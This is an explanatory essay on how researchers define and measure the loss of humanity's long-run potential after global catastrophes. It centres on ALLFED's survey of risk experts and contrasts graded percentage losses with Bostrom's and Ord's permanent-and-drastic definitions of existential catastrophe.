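# Defining and Measuring the Loss of Humanity's Future Potential After a Global Catastrophe

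## What the survey question asks and the losses it lists

Researchers who study global catastrophes, such as nuclear wars, pandemics and very large volcanic eruptions, can measure the harm in deaths or economic damage. Some also try to measure the share of everything humanity could still achieve, over thousands or even billions of years, that a catastrophe would take away. They call this a loss of humanity's potential, and a few have estimated it as a percentage.

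The best-documented attempt comes from the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a non-governmental organization that studies how to keep people fed after severe shocks to the food supply. In 2018 it began asking researchers on global catastrophic risk what percentage of humanity's potential certain catastrophes would destroy. It sent the survey to 32 people in all, and eight replied. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) printed the full wording in *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*.

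Respondents first read a short preamble. Its premise is that civilization from Earth "has potential to spread to the galaxy and possibly beyond". Global catastrophes could reduce that potential, either directly or through the further conflict they set off. ALLFED then listed five routes by which this could happen, in this order:

1. Humanity goes extinct.
2. Humanity loses industrial civilization (society that runs on electricity, machines and mass production) and does not recover it.
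3. Humanity loses "anthropological civilization", which the survey explains as "basically cities", and recovers neither cities nor industry.
4. Human values become worse, in a way that makes further global catastrophes more likely.
5. Worse values end up in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human intellectual tasks at least as well as people can.

The list ends with "etc.", so respondents could count other losses too. One person might have included a long-lasting world dictatorship, while another might not have thought of it. Both would have followed the instructions, and nobody could tell from their percentages which of them had included it.

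The five routes also overlap. The third includes the second, since people who permanently lose cities have, as the route is described, also lost industry. Any of the later routes can also end in the first, extinction. Denkenberger and colleagues point out that if civilization went long enough without recovering, a natural disaster such as an asteroid impact could kill the survivors. If that happened 50,000 years after a nuclear war, a respondent could count the loss under extinction or under cities, but should not count it under both.

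### The questions

Six questions follow the preamble, three about each of two catastrophes. The first catastrophe is a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia, with thousands of weapons. Its importance for a food organization lies in the smoke: burning cities could block the sun for five to ten years and cause harvests to fail far outside the countries at war. ALLFED asked for:

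- the reduction in humanity's potential from such a war, supposing that ALLFED had never existed;
- the share of that long-run harm which ALLFED's work so far would avert, including the chance that governments would find its papers on the web during the catastrophe;
- the further share that about $100 million of planning, research and development on "alternate foods" would avert.

Alternate foods, which ALLFED now calls resilient foods, need little or no sunlight. Examples include mushrooms and protein from bacteria that digest natural gas.

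The other three questions repeat this for catastrophes that suddenly cut world agricultural output by 10%. ALLFED's examples were a regional nuclear war, such as one between India and Pakistan, and a volcanic eruption like the one that caused the "year without a summer" in 1816. Denkenberger and colleagues sort food shocks by order of magnitude, so the 10% class covers losses from 3% to 30%, which are larger than any disruption of the past half century. These smaller shocks belong in a survey about the far future partly because hunger could cause instability, which could lead to the full-scale nuclear war of the first three questions.

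Respondents rated their confidence in each percentage from 1 to 10. The survey doesn't define what a 4 or a 9 means.

ALLFED asked each respondent for a single figure for the whole effect of a catastrophe, not a figure for each route. Someone who feared extinction and someone who feared bad values could both have written 20%, and their answers can't be separated by route afterwards. A smaller ambiguity is that the question asks for the reduction "from" a nuclear war. Denkenberger and colleagues treat the answer as the loss that would follow if the war happened, because their model multiplies it by a separate estimate of how likely war is in a given year. Most people would probably read the question that way, but the wording does not rule out a respondent who had already discounted for the chance that no war occurs.

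### Global and existential catastrophes

The vocabulary behind the survey is about two decades old. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field's literature and found that definitions of its two central terms still vary. They report that "global catastrophic risk" commonly means the risk that a significant fraction of all people die, or that well-being falls significantly on a global scale. So a global catastrophe is an event that severely harms people across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. They describe COVID-19 as one of the closest events to this in recent history.

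An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-run potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of existential risk in 2002, defining it as the risk of an outcome that would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors' descendants rebuilt everything within a few centuries and went on as before.

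Both of Bostrom's outcomes depend on what "potential" means. It is the value that civilization originating on Earth could still achieve. Denkenberger and colleagues assume that this value has a finite upper limit, and they include the lives of any morally significant beings descended from humanity, such as AIs or "posthumans" (people changed so much by technology that they are no longer human in the usual sense). But the survey's preamble does not specify whether potential means the best future humanity could reach or an average over the futures it might get, good and bad. These two definitions can give quite different percentages for the same catastrophe, and researchers disagree about which to use.

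The fifth route depends on lock-in, which means fixing values or institutions for so long that later generations cannot change them. The survey mentions only worse values "being placed into" AGI. In the body of their paper, Denkenberger and colleagues add that AGI could lock those values in, which is what makes this a long-run loss. They seem to have in mind that a catastrophe leaves people crueler or less trusting, these people or their children build AGI, and the AGI then preserves an outlook that would otherwise have faded. This differs from the better-known worry that an AGI will pursue goals its makers never wanted, because here the AGI may do just what its makers want, after a catastrophe has changed their values for the worse.

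The fourth route, worse human values, also resembles a concept in the literature. Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term cost-effectiveness of interventions for loss of electricity/industry*, use the term "existential risk factor" for something that makes extinction more likely without causing it by itself. They apply it to the collapse of industry, which would leave humanity less able to coordinate and to use technology against other dangers. Worse values fit this definition too, at least as the survey describes them, because they do harm by making further catastrophes more likely.

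### Why ALLFED wanted a single percentage

Funders of existential risk work had made AGI safety, the effort to keep AGI from doing severe harm, a top priority. ALLFED asked the question because its researchers wanted to know whether a dollar spent on resilient foods would do more or less for the long-run future than a dollar spent on AGI safety. The two kinds of work guard against very different events, so comparing them requires a common unit.

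One possible measure was the absolute value of the future. The AGI safety model that ALLFED's researchers borrowed from the Oxford Prioritisation Project was designed to estimate this value in "human-equivalent well-being-adjusted life-years". *Cost-Effectiveness of Foods for Global Catastrophes* (Denkenberger, 2018) left that part out and measured only the percentage of the far future that each kind of work would save or improve.

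A simplified version of the calculation shows why that is enough. Let *V* be the value of humanity's long-run potential, whatever it is. Let *p* be the yearly probability of a catastrophe, *T* the number of years for which preparation stays useful, *L* the fraction of potential lost if the catastrophe happens, *m* the share of that loss which preparation averts, and *C* the cost. For small *p*, the benefit per dollar is roughly

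*p* × *T* × *L* × *m* × *V* / *C*

In an invented example, a catastrophe has a 1% yearly probability over 20 years and would cause a 10% loss of *V*. Preparation costs $100 million and averts 30% of that loss, so it saves an expected 0.6% of *V*, or about 6 × 10⁻¹¹ of *V* per dollar. The benefit of AGI safety is also a fraction of *V* per dollar, so *V* cancels when one is divided by the other, and the comparison doesn't require an estimate of what the future is worth. It does require assuming that *V* is the same in both halves of the comparison, which Denkenberger and colleagues do explicitly.

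They are less comfortable with another simplification, which is to model food catastrophes and AGI as independent. They concede that the two should depend on each other, since a nuclear war might prevent AGI from ever being built. The survey's fifth route is a link of this kind.

In this calculation, *L* is the survey's percentage. When Denkenberger and colleagues tested the version of their model that used the survey answers, the loss of potential from a 10% agricultural shortfall affected the result more than any other input, including the cost of the work and the probability of nuclear war.

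The survey also has some weight because of who ran it. Jehn and colleagues name ALLFED among a handful of key institutions where many of the field's most prolific authors work, and David Denkenberger and Seth Baum have published more documents than anyone else in their data. The list is therefore a fair guide to how a central group in a small field has thought about lost potential, but weaker evidence that researchers in general would list the same five routes.

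### How the list grew

An earlier version of the model by ALLFED's researchers counted only one way of losing the future, a collapse of civilization with no recovery. It calculated the loss by multiplying the probability of collapse by the probability of non-recovery. For example, if a catastrophe had a 30% chance of causing collapse, and a collapsed civilization had a 10% chance of never recovering, the catastrophe would have a 3% chance of ending humanity's prospects. In *My cause selection*, Denkenberger also stresses the danger that technological civilization would not recover. He writes that he is open to arguments about other changes to the far future's course but thinks they need more development.

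In the 2018 post he widened the model to include the possibility that one catastrophe makes others more likely, with totalitarianism as his example, and the possibility that worse values end up in AGI. He also reported the survey's first results there. In 2022, Denkenberger and colleagues describe the change as a realization that there were other routes to long-run harm. They do not derive the five routes from a general theory of how a future can go wrong, which may be why the list includes "etc."

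The cost-effectiveness of alternate foods relative to AGI safety rose about tenfold from the 2017 version of the model. Denkenberger attributed this largely to the greater long-run harm that appeared once the model covered more than collapse and non-recovery. He revised the AGI half of the model at the same time, but that revision made AGI safety look twice as good, which on its own would have lowered the relative cost-effectiveness of alternate foods. A researcher who doubts the added routes to long-run harm therefore has reason to doubt much of the increase.

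### How likely, and how much

The old model needed only probabilities, because it treated every collapse without recovery as the same outcome, the failure of humanity to fulfill its potential. Worse values, however, might spoil nearly all of the future or only a little of it, and they might last for two generations or forever. Allowing for partial losses means estimating both how likely the catastrophe is to lead to each route and how much of humanity's potential would be lost if it does.

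A respondent's final percentage doesn't show which kind of loss they had in mind. A 1% chance of extinction, which would destroy all of humanity's potential, reduces expected potential by 1%. A 10% chance of a change in values that would destroy a tenth of that potential reduces it by the same amount. Someone deciding what to prevent would want to know which loss the answer reflects.

Neither the likelihood nor the size of these losses is simple to estimate. The likelihood of permanently losing industry and cities depends on the chance that a catastrophe destroys them and the chance that nobody ever rebuilds them. The size of that loss depends on what a permanently pre-industrial humanity would be worth. For values, much depends on how long a change for the worse would last and whether AGI arrives before it has faded. Even the size of the loss from extinction, which would seem to be total,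 depends on whether another intelligent species might later take humanity's place and whether that species' achievements should count.

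## The view that loss is a percentage of the long-run future

Denkenberger and colleagues treat lost potential as a matter of degree. In their models, a catastrophe can reduce the future's value by 3% or 40% without killing everyone or ruling out recovery. Either figure can be compared with the 100% loss that most people would assign to extinction. Bostrom's definition, by contrast, only distinguishes events that permanently and drastically curtail humanity's potential from those that don't.

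### Why potential might come in degrees

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) give the clearest argument for no longer treating the loss of potential as a yes-or-no question. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. It's unclear whether this is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. People would have the same reasons to prevent this regime as to prevent one with no escape at all, so it seems wrong to say it isn't. But if humanity does escape and recover, the loss wasn't permanent, and calling it an existential catastrophe becomes very odd. Cotton-Barratt and Ord conclude that "potential isn't binary", and propose that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

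Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose the future is worth 50 units on average, life under the regime is worth nothing, and humanity has a 10% chance of escaping with its old prospects intact. The takeover then cuts expected value from 50 to 5. If the rulers later find a way to prevent any escape, expected value falls from 5 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord would count these as two existential catastrophes, since each destroys most of the expected value left at the time.

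Their definition still has a cut-off, "a large fraction", because they want to pick out a class of events. It is hard to say where the cut-off should be. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that 90% would do but 50% would also be reasonable. ALLFED's researchers avoid the problem by using the fraction lost as the measure. If nothing special happens at 50% or 90%, a 30% loss is also worth preventing, and on this view it matters three tenths as much as a total loss.

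Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, had already reached a similar position by a different argument. He noticed that the usual case for reducing existential risk depends on the claims that the future could be overwhelmingly good and that an existential risk of x% lowers its expected value by x%. But other changes could also raise the value of the entire future by a fraction. For example, if children grew up with a somewhat better morality than their parents had, small differences in social norms, political systems and traditions might persist for a very long time, even if the risk of catastrophe did not change.

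Beckstead calls such an effect a trajectory change. He uses "trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the world's future unfolds, including how rich and happy people are, what technology they have, and how well things are going overall. He suggests picturing it as a set of graphs over time. Some good deeds only move the world along these graphs faster, but a trajectory change alters their shape. Preventing an existential catastrophe would be an extreme case, and the loss of a well-loved species of dolphin would be a much smaller one. Usage has since varied, and *Past and future trajectory changes* excludes both existential catastrophes and anything that would have happened a bit later anyway.

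A small change for the worse might not last long enough to matter. Beckstead replies that future people can usually fix the problems they inherit, but they may not try if they have also inherited values that stop them from seeing a problem. A convention may also become so entrenched that replacing it isn't worth the effort, as with the QWERTY keyboard, though he has much longer-lasting effects in mind. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* makes the related point that a society may have several stable long-run states, and that early actions could affect which one it ends up in. If either argument is right, ALLFED has good reason to include worse values in its list, even where they never lead to extinction.

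A graded measure can also count temporary harm. Suppose civilization would last a billion years, with equal value in each year and a fixed end date, and a war sets everything back by a thousand years. The loss is one millionth of the total. Beckstead considers even a one-millionth improvement in the expected future large enough for his argument, but a loss of that size is negligible next to one of 10% or 20%. A temporary harm therefore affects ALLFED's percentages mainly if it causes lasting damage. A 10% fall in food production might be over within a few years, so nearly all of the long-run loss would have to come from the wars or mistrust that followed.

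With the graded measure, researchers can compare events as different as this shortfall and a nuclear war. In the version of the model that used the survey answers, Denkenberger and colleagues found that preparing for 10% shortfalls did about as much for the far future, per dollar, as preparing for full-scale nuclear war. Each shortfall did less long-run harm, but shortfalls were more likely. In a second version, with inputs chosen by Anders Sandberg, preparing for shortfalls was about a hundred times less cost-effective than preparing for nuclear war. The two versions' results differ greatly but are in the same unit. Under a yes-or-no definition, the models could have counted only the chance that a shortfall ends in an existential catastrophe, not any partial damage to the future.

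People can mistake the percentage for a probability. An online forum user's table of risk estimates listed existential catastrophe at 0.30% a year, credited to Denkenberger, and 0.10% a year, credited to Sandberg. Denkenberger replied that these figures were for the reduction in long-term potential, which could include changes too small to count as existential, such as "slightly worse values ending up in locked-in AI".

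### A formula for the loss

None of this requires much mathematics. Let *V* be the value of the long-run future and *C* the catastrophe. The loss of potential is

*L* = 1 − E[*V* | *C*] / E[*V* | no *C*]

where E[*V* | *C*] is the expected value of the future if the catastrophe happens and E[*V* | no *C*] is the expected value if it doesn't. If the two are equal, *L* is zero. If the catastrophe leaves nothing of value, *L* is 1, or 100%.

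This definition suits ALLFED's models because it makes their multiplication exact. If a catastrophe has probability *p*, the expected value of the future as things stand is

E[*V*] = (1 − *pL*) × E[*V* | no *C*]

so the risk of the catastrophe costs a share *p* × *L* of what the future would otherwise be worth. Beckstead's claim about an x% existential risk is the special case in which *L* is 1.

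Cotton-Barratt and Ord make a slightly different comparison, between expected value before an event and expected value after it. The value beforehand already allows for the chance that the event will happen. If the future is worth 50 without a war and 40 with one, and war has a 20% probability, the expected value beforehand is 48. The outbreak of war then lowers it by 8, or about 17%, whereas the formula above gives 20%. For a war with a 1% probability, the two answers are 19.8% and 20%, so the choice makes little difference to ALLFED's calculations.

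Losses from successive catastrophes compound. Two losses of 20% leave 64% of the original value, because the second removes 20% of the 80% that remained after the first.

The word "if" raises a more serious difficulty. The fact that a war has happened is evidence about what kind of world we live in, apart from any damage the war does. Suppose half of the possible worlds have prudent governments and a future worth 70, and the other half have reckless governments and a future worth 30. One in five reckless governments goes to war, no prudent ones do, and the war causes no lasting harm. The expected value is 30 given a war and about 52 without one, so the formula gives a loss of 43% for a harmless war. Greaves prefers a version that avoids this by considering what would follow if someone brought the event about and left everything else as it was. Someone answering ALLFED's question should do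 the same, and count only the harm that the war would cause.

Measuring loss as a fraction of the future's value also requires deciding which future would have zero value. Greaves sets this zero point by defining the value of humanity's future as the amount that would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This definition makes immediate extinction a 100% loss and excludes value that exists whether or not humanity does, such as the happiness of distant aliens.

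With that zero, the formula works only for people who expect the future to be well worth having. Someone might see an even chance of a future worth 100 and a terrible one worth −98. The average is 1, so a war that lowered it to −9 would be a loss of 1,000%. If the average started out negative, a change for the worse would show up as a gain. Even an optimist could get an answer above 100% if the catastrophe led to a future worse than extinction. ALLFED's questions didn't specify whether respondents could give an answer above 100%.

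Denkenberger and colleagues concede that over billions of years, unforeseen events, extremely good or bad, are likely and could outweigh the effects of deliberate action. Such events could also bring the two expected values in the formula closer together. If some unrelated upheaval would remake human values in 10,000 years anyway, a war's effect on values would stop mattering at that point, and *L* would be much smaller than it looked from the first few centuries. Denkenberger and colleagues suggest that later work could model a period of less than 1,000 years, which would avoid part of the problem of unforeseen events but would not measure the whole of humanity's potential.

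### What the percentage is a percentage of

The percentage lost depends on the baseline, which so far has been the expected future. Suppose the best attainable future is worth 100, the expected future is worth 50, and a war lowers the expected future to 40. The loss is 10 units, which is 20% of the original expected future and 10% of the best one. If "potential" means the best future that humanity could still reach, the war may have caused no loss, because a future worth 100 might still be attainable, only less likely.

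The same three baselines give different figures for extinction, which is worth zero here:

| Baseline | Loss from the war | Loss from extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Expected future (50) | 20% | 100% |
| Best attainable future (100), compared with the drop in expected value | 10% | 50% |
| Best future still attainable | 0% | 100% |

In the middle row, extinction is a loss of only half of the maximum because humanity was expected to achieve only half of it anyway. The war is a fifth as bad as extinction in both of the first two rows, so the choice between them doesn't affect this ratio as long as everyone uses the same row. But if one person answers 20% and another answers 10%, and both mean the same 10 units, averaging their answers gives 15%, which is correct under neither definition.

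Denkenberger and colleagues don't settle which baseline they intend. They describe a finite upper limit on the value that humanity can achieve, and call this limit the "potential of humanity or far future value". Read literally, this makes the best attainable future the baseline. But the model of AGI safety that they adapted starts from the expected value of the far future, and their own calculation multiplies probabilities by losses, which makes most sense for expected values. So they probably meant the expected future, which is also the only baseline in the table under which the war causes some loss and extinction causes a 100% loss. The survey respondents, however, saw only the word "potential".

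### Whether value has an upper limit

The upper limit matters even if it isn't the baseline, because without one the expected value of the future might be infinite, and the formula's result would then be undefined.

Sandberg has defended the assumption elsewhere on the basis of physics. In *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, Sandberg and Manheim (2021) assume a single universe that obeys the laws of physics as we now understand them, where nothing travels faster than light and every being that values anything does so with a physical brain. If the world economy grew by 2% a year, it would be 10⁸⁶⁰ times its present size in 100,000 years. But in that time humanity could not get beyond the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light-years across and whose neighbourhood contains about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms of mass. They calculate that even if people instantly turned all of that mass into human beings,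 each of whom produced as much every year as the whole world does today, growth would average only about 0.1% a year over those 100,000 years.

In the longer run, the matter people can reach grows at most with the cube of time, because they can spread outward in every direction but no faster than light. Any steady percentage growth eventually exceeds cubic growth, so economic growth has to slow down.

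Value may include more than economic output, and for this broader kind of value Sandberg and Manheim rely on limits to information. The space that humanity could reach in 100,000 years can store at most about 10¹³⁴ bits, which allows a vast but finite number of arrangements. The physical beings who judge some arrangements better than others have limits too. Sandberg and Manheim conclude that the value our decisions can affect is finite unless physics is wrong in fairly fundamental ways. They don't claim that anyone should give zero probability to infinite value.

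The formula for *L* can work in some cases even if the value of the future has no upper limit. Suppose the possible futures are worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on without end. If each future is a quarter as likely as the one before, the average value is finite and the formula works. But if each is half as likely as the one before, every future adds the same amount to the average, which is therefore infinite. Suppose that, in this second case, a war halves the probability of each future and the remaining probability goes to outcomes with no value. Most people would call this a 50% loss, but the formula gives no defined result because it divides one infinite quantity by another.

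A small chance of an infinitely good future causes the same trouble. *The upper limit of value*, a response on the Effective Altruism Forum to Sandberg and Manheim, puts the chance that we misunderstand physics in this respect at more than 0.1%. That is too high to ignore, and any chance above zero of infinite value makes the expected value infinite. Beckstead calls the wider problem "fanaticism", the view that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He finds that the simplest assumptions behind his own thesis lead to fanaticism, and that rejecting fanaticism conflicts with other principles that seem very obvious. He has no solution, and advises that we keep using the inconsistent principles, tastefully, until somebody finds better ones.

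Mathematicians have ways to compare infinite quantities. *Evaluating the Infinite* values infinite sums using the hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that includes infinitely large ones. On this approach, a war that cut the chance of an infinitely good future from 0.1% to 0.05% would be a loss of almost exactly 50%. But if a war didn't change that chance, the loss would be almost exactly 0%, even if the war destroyed everything of finite value. The hyperreals would therefore make the division possible, but the resulting percentage would be useless for comparing ordinary catastrophes, which is what it was meant for. ALLFED needs to treat value as finite, or at least set the infinite cases aside, and Sandberg and Manheim give a reasonable argument for doing so.

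A finite limit can still be very high, which also affects the percentages. In a forum comment, Denkenberger sketched a series of possible futures, each far larger than the last: technology stagnates; about ten billion people live on Earth for a billion years; AI surrounds the Sun with machines that capture its energy; AI settles the galaxy; or AI settles many galaxies. Suppose that value rises with the number of lives, that the galactic future is a billion times better than the one on Earth, and that it has a 10% chance of happening. A catastrophe that confined humanity to Earth forever would then eliminate more than 99.9% of expected value, even if people lived there in health and peace for a billion years.

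Someone who thinks space settlement is impossible would put the same loss near zero. So might someone who thinks additional lives add less and less value once very many people have lived, a view Beckstead discusses and rejects. ALLFED's preamble, which opens with the prospect of spreading to the galaxy, probably led respondents toward the larger scale.

### Adding up the routes

Anyone who answers ALLFED's question with a single percentage has to combine several routes, at least roughly. The safest method is to list end states that can't occur together, give them probabilities that add up to 100%, multiply each probability by the share of value lost, and add the results. For a large war, with invented numbers, this might look as follows:

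| End state | Probability | Share of value lost | Contribution to the loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 100% | 2.00 |
| Cities and industry gone for good | 3% | 100% | 3.00 |
| Industry alone gone for good | 5% | 99% | 4.95 |
| Worse values fixed by AI | 20% | 20% | 4.00 |
| Higher risk of later catastrophes | 30% | 5% | 1.50 |
| No lasting harm | 40% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Total | 100% | | 15.45 |

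The war destroys about 15.5% of the future's expected value. Extinction and permanent collapse account for just under 10 of those percentage points. The rest, more than a third of the total, comes from partial losses that a yes-or-no definition would probably leave out.

Because the routes overlap, a respondent might easily count the 3% for lost cities twice by also including it in the row for industry, which makes that row 8%. This adds almost 3 points to the estimated loss, raising it to about 18.4%, though nothing about the war has changed. In a written table the mistake is easy to catch, because the probabilities now add up to 103%. A respondent who thinks "extinction, plus loss of industry, plus loss of cities" and writes down one number has no list of probabilities to check.

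The last two routes on ALLFED's list are harder to fit into the table. Worse human values that make further catastrophes more likely change the odds of other end states rather than being an end state themselves. The 5% in the table could mean an extra one-in-twenty chance of extinction some centuries later, in which case the top row has to exclude those extinctions to avoid double counting. A war could also both worsen the values that people build into AI and make later catastrophes more likely. If the two effects are independent, this combination leaves 80% × 95% = 76% of the future's value, a loss of 24%, and should have its own row.

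When an early disaster leads to a later one, the analyst has to decide which row the case belongs in. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine an inescapable totalitarian regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture and kills everyone. They argue that most of the damage was done when the regime took over, since something would eventually have ended humanity after that. By the same reasoning, a collapse that humanity could never have recovered from belongs under collapse, even if an asteroid eventually kills the survivors. The choice of row doesn't change the total if the share lost is the same.

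Denkenberger seems to favour splitting the question into parts. Another forum user proposed asking how likely an event is to kill everyone and, if it doesn't, how it would change humanity's chance of eventually reaching a secure interstellar state, allowing for several collapses and recoveries. Denkenberger replied that he liked the extra terms and thought they would make the modelling more accurate.

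### The open list and the change from "civilization" to "humanity"

The "etc." at the end of ALLFED's list would also need its own row. Suppose a respondent gives a 4% chance to a world dictatorship that destroys half of the future's value. If the respondent takes that 4% from the "no lasting harm" row, the total rises by 2 percentage points, to about 17.5%. But the table might already include the dictatorship. Denkenberger and colleagues mention global totalitarianism as an example of a further catastrophe that the trauma of the first could make more likely, which would put it under worse human values. A respondent who counted it both there and under "etc." would repeat the mistake about cities and industry in a form that is much harder to notice.

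Respondents also had to decide whose potential they were estimating. The preamble refers to "Earth-derived civilization" and how catastrophes could reduce "the potential of this civilization", but the questions refer to "the potential of humanity". Many writers in the field use the two phrases interchangeably. Beckstead, for instance, says he uses "humanity" to include any valuable successors we might have. Denkenberger and colleagues give a similar explanation in the body of their paper, but it wasn't part of the survey text.

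The difference matters when humans disappear and something else carries on. If machines replaced us and built a flourishing civilization, Earth-derived civilization would have kept most of its potential, while humanity in the narrow sense would have lost all of it. In the invented example above, extinction contributes only 2 points, so a respondent who expected successors to recover half of the lost value would lower the total by 1 point. For a catastrophe whose main danger is extinction, the same expectation could halve the total.

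### Catastrophes that might improve the future

*L* is negative if the future is worth more on average with an event than without it. Such an event is a gain, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord call a very large one an existential eucatastrophe, borrowing J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better at the end of a fairy tale. Their main example is the origin of life. Escape from a seemingly permanent dictatorship would be another.

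Few people expect a nuclear war to be a eucatastrophe, but some of its effects could improve the future. Denkenberger and colleagues note that a war might prevent AGI from ever being developed, which could be better or worse for the future. Suppose that AGI has a 10% chance of destroying all future value if there is no war, and that a war would lower this to 5% by giving people more time to prepare. The war would then raise the chance of getting past AGI safely from 90% to 95%, which multiplies expected value by about 1.06. If this effect is independent of the 15.5% loss in the table, the net loss would be about 10.8%. If the war instead left AGI in the hands of crueler or more desperate people, the danger would increase and the loss would be larger than 15.5%.

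Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, argues that we should expect global catastrophes that don't lead to extinction to make the long-term future worse. Rozendal thinks that whether extinction would also make it worse depends partly on how much credence a person gives to totalism, which adds up all the well-being in the world, and to asymmetric views, which give suffering more weight than happiness. Under a strongly asymmetric view, a future with a great deal of happiness and some terrible suffering could be worth less than nothing, in which case losing it would not be bad.

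ALLFED's respondents had little encouragement to consider any of this. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that asking for a "reduction in potential" assumes that nuclear war has a net-negative effect, which could bias the answers in favour of resilient foods. A respondent who thought the war had a one-in-four chance of improving the future should have subtracted that possible gain before answering. Some may have done so, but respondents could naturally have read the question as asking only about the harm.

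## The view that only a permanent and drastic loss counts

Most writers on existential risk use a yes-or-no definition like Bostrom's instead of expressing lost potential as a percentage. Under this kind of definition, a loss must be both permanent and drastic to count, which excludes temporary setbacks, however severe, and small permanent losses.

### Bostrom's and Ord's classes

Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. The harm can be personal, local or global, and either endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm, or at least cope with it. A terminal harm kills or irreversibly cripples them. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a genocide is local and terminal. Existential risks are both global and terminal.

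Bostrom classes some appalling events as endurable, including a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire that lasts for a decade, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He also writes that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan is not an existential risk, since it would not permanently thwart humanity's potential. ALLFED, by contrast, asked how much of humanity's potential such a war would destroy, partly because it might lead to a much larger war. Bostrom doesn't discuss that possibility. He does count all-out nuclear war between the United States and Russia as an existential risk, partly because nobody can be sure that humanity would survive it.

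In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". He replaced these in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) with four classes based on technological maturity, which is roughly the point where a civilization has almost all the technology it could ever have:

- **Human extinction:** humanity dies out before it reaches technological maturity.
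- **Permanent stagnation:** humanity survives but never gets there.
- **Flawed realization:** humanity gets there but achieves only a small fraction of the value it could have achieved.
- **Subsequent ruination:** humanity gets there with good prospects and later loses them for good.

The last two can happen without any sudden disaster. One of the "whimpers" Bostrom described in 2002 is a civilization of digital minds that copy themselves and compete for resources. Minds that only work outcompete those that spend some of their time on things we value, such as play. Eventually, nothing we would care about might be left. Bostrom would also count it as an existential disaster if humanity stagnated because the technology for going further proved too difficult, even if people went on living comfortably.

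In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He classifies these catastrophes by the kind of future they lock in: a world without humans (extinction), a world without civilization (unrecoverable collapse), or a world with civilization in a terrible form, "with little or no value" (unrecoverable dystopia). He leaves the threshold vague, but says that most of our potential must be gone, with very little remaining.

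### Where ALLFED's routes fit

Neither author wrote with ALLFED's list in mind, and only some of its routes have an obvious place.

| ALLFED's route | Bostrom's 2013 class | Ord's class |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Human extinction, or subsequent ruination if it comes after technological maturity | Extinction |
| Industry gone for good | Permanent stagnation | Unclear, because civilization in some form remains |
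| Cities gone for good | Permanent stagnation | Unrecoverable collapse |
| Worse human values that make further catastrophes more likely | None, unless a later catastrophe qualifies | None, unless a later catastrophe qualifies |
| Worse values placed into AGI | Flawed realization, if little value is left | Unrecoverable dystopia, if little value is left |

The permanent loss of industry is hard to place in Ord's three classes of existential catastrophe. If people kept cities, laws and writing but never again had electricity, they would still have a civilization, and it needn't be a terrible one. But the loss would meet his general definition if most of humanity's potential depended on technology.

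Slightly worse values are harder to fit into this view. A nuclear war might leave people a little less concerned about strangers, and AGI might then preserve this attitude forever in a rich and mostly free civilization. If the future were 5% less valuable as a result, the loss would be permanent but far from drastic. It would fit none of Bostrom's or Ord's classes, but Denkenberger meant ALLFED's percentages to include such losses.

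The fourth route has no class of its own because it only changes the odds of other outcomes. Even values that fade after two generations could do permanent damage this way if they caused a war before fading.

### Why draw a line at all

People can usually learn from disasters and try again. Bostrom notes that humanity learned to handle risks such as dangerous animals, epidemics, earthquakes and wars through trial and error. This can't work for an existential catastrophe, because there would be no second attempt. This is the argument from permanence for giving special attention to harms that nobody could later repair.

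A permanent loss is also larger than a temporary one, as the earlier example of a thousand-year setback showed. Bostrom has estimated elsewhere that reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years in settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of that length would use up only about 1% of the time available.

Drawing a line also makes it easier to decide what to work on. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. Someone who follows it doesn't need to know whether a particular dictatorship would destroy 96% or 99% of the future's value. They also don't need to settle every disagreement about what a good future would be like, as long as they can recognize the outcomes that nearly everyone would consider ruinous.

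These arguments support requiring that a loss be permanent better than they support requiring that it be drastic. We can't repair a permanent loss, which is a good reason to care about permanence, but this is as true of a 5% loss as of a 95% loss. If one policy would prevent a 1% chance of extinction and another would prevent a certain and permanent 5% loss, the second saves five times as much expected value. Someone following Maxipok would choose the first. To defend that choice, they would have to argue that permanent small losses are rare, or that we can't predict them well enough to prevent them. Bostrom says that Maxipok isn't absolutely valid, so he could make an exception here.

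### Looking back or looking forward

Greaves examines how to define existential catastrophe once the term covers more than extinction. In one version, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Whether an event qualifies therefore depends on how the future turns out. If a seemingly permanent dictatorship fell after 30 years and did no lasting damage, it was never an existential catastrophe, whatever people believed while it lasted.

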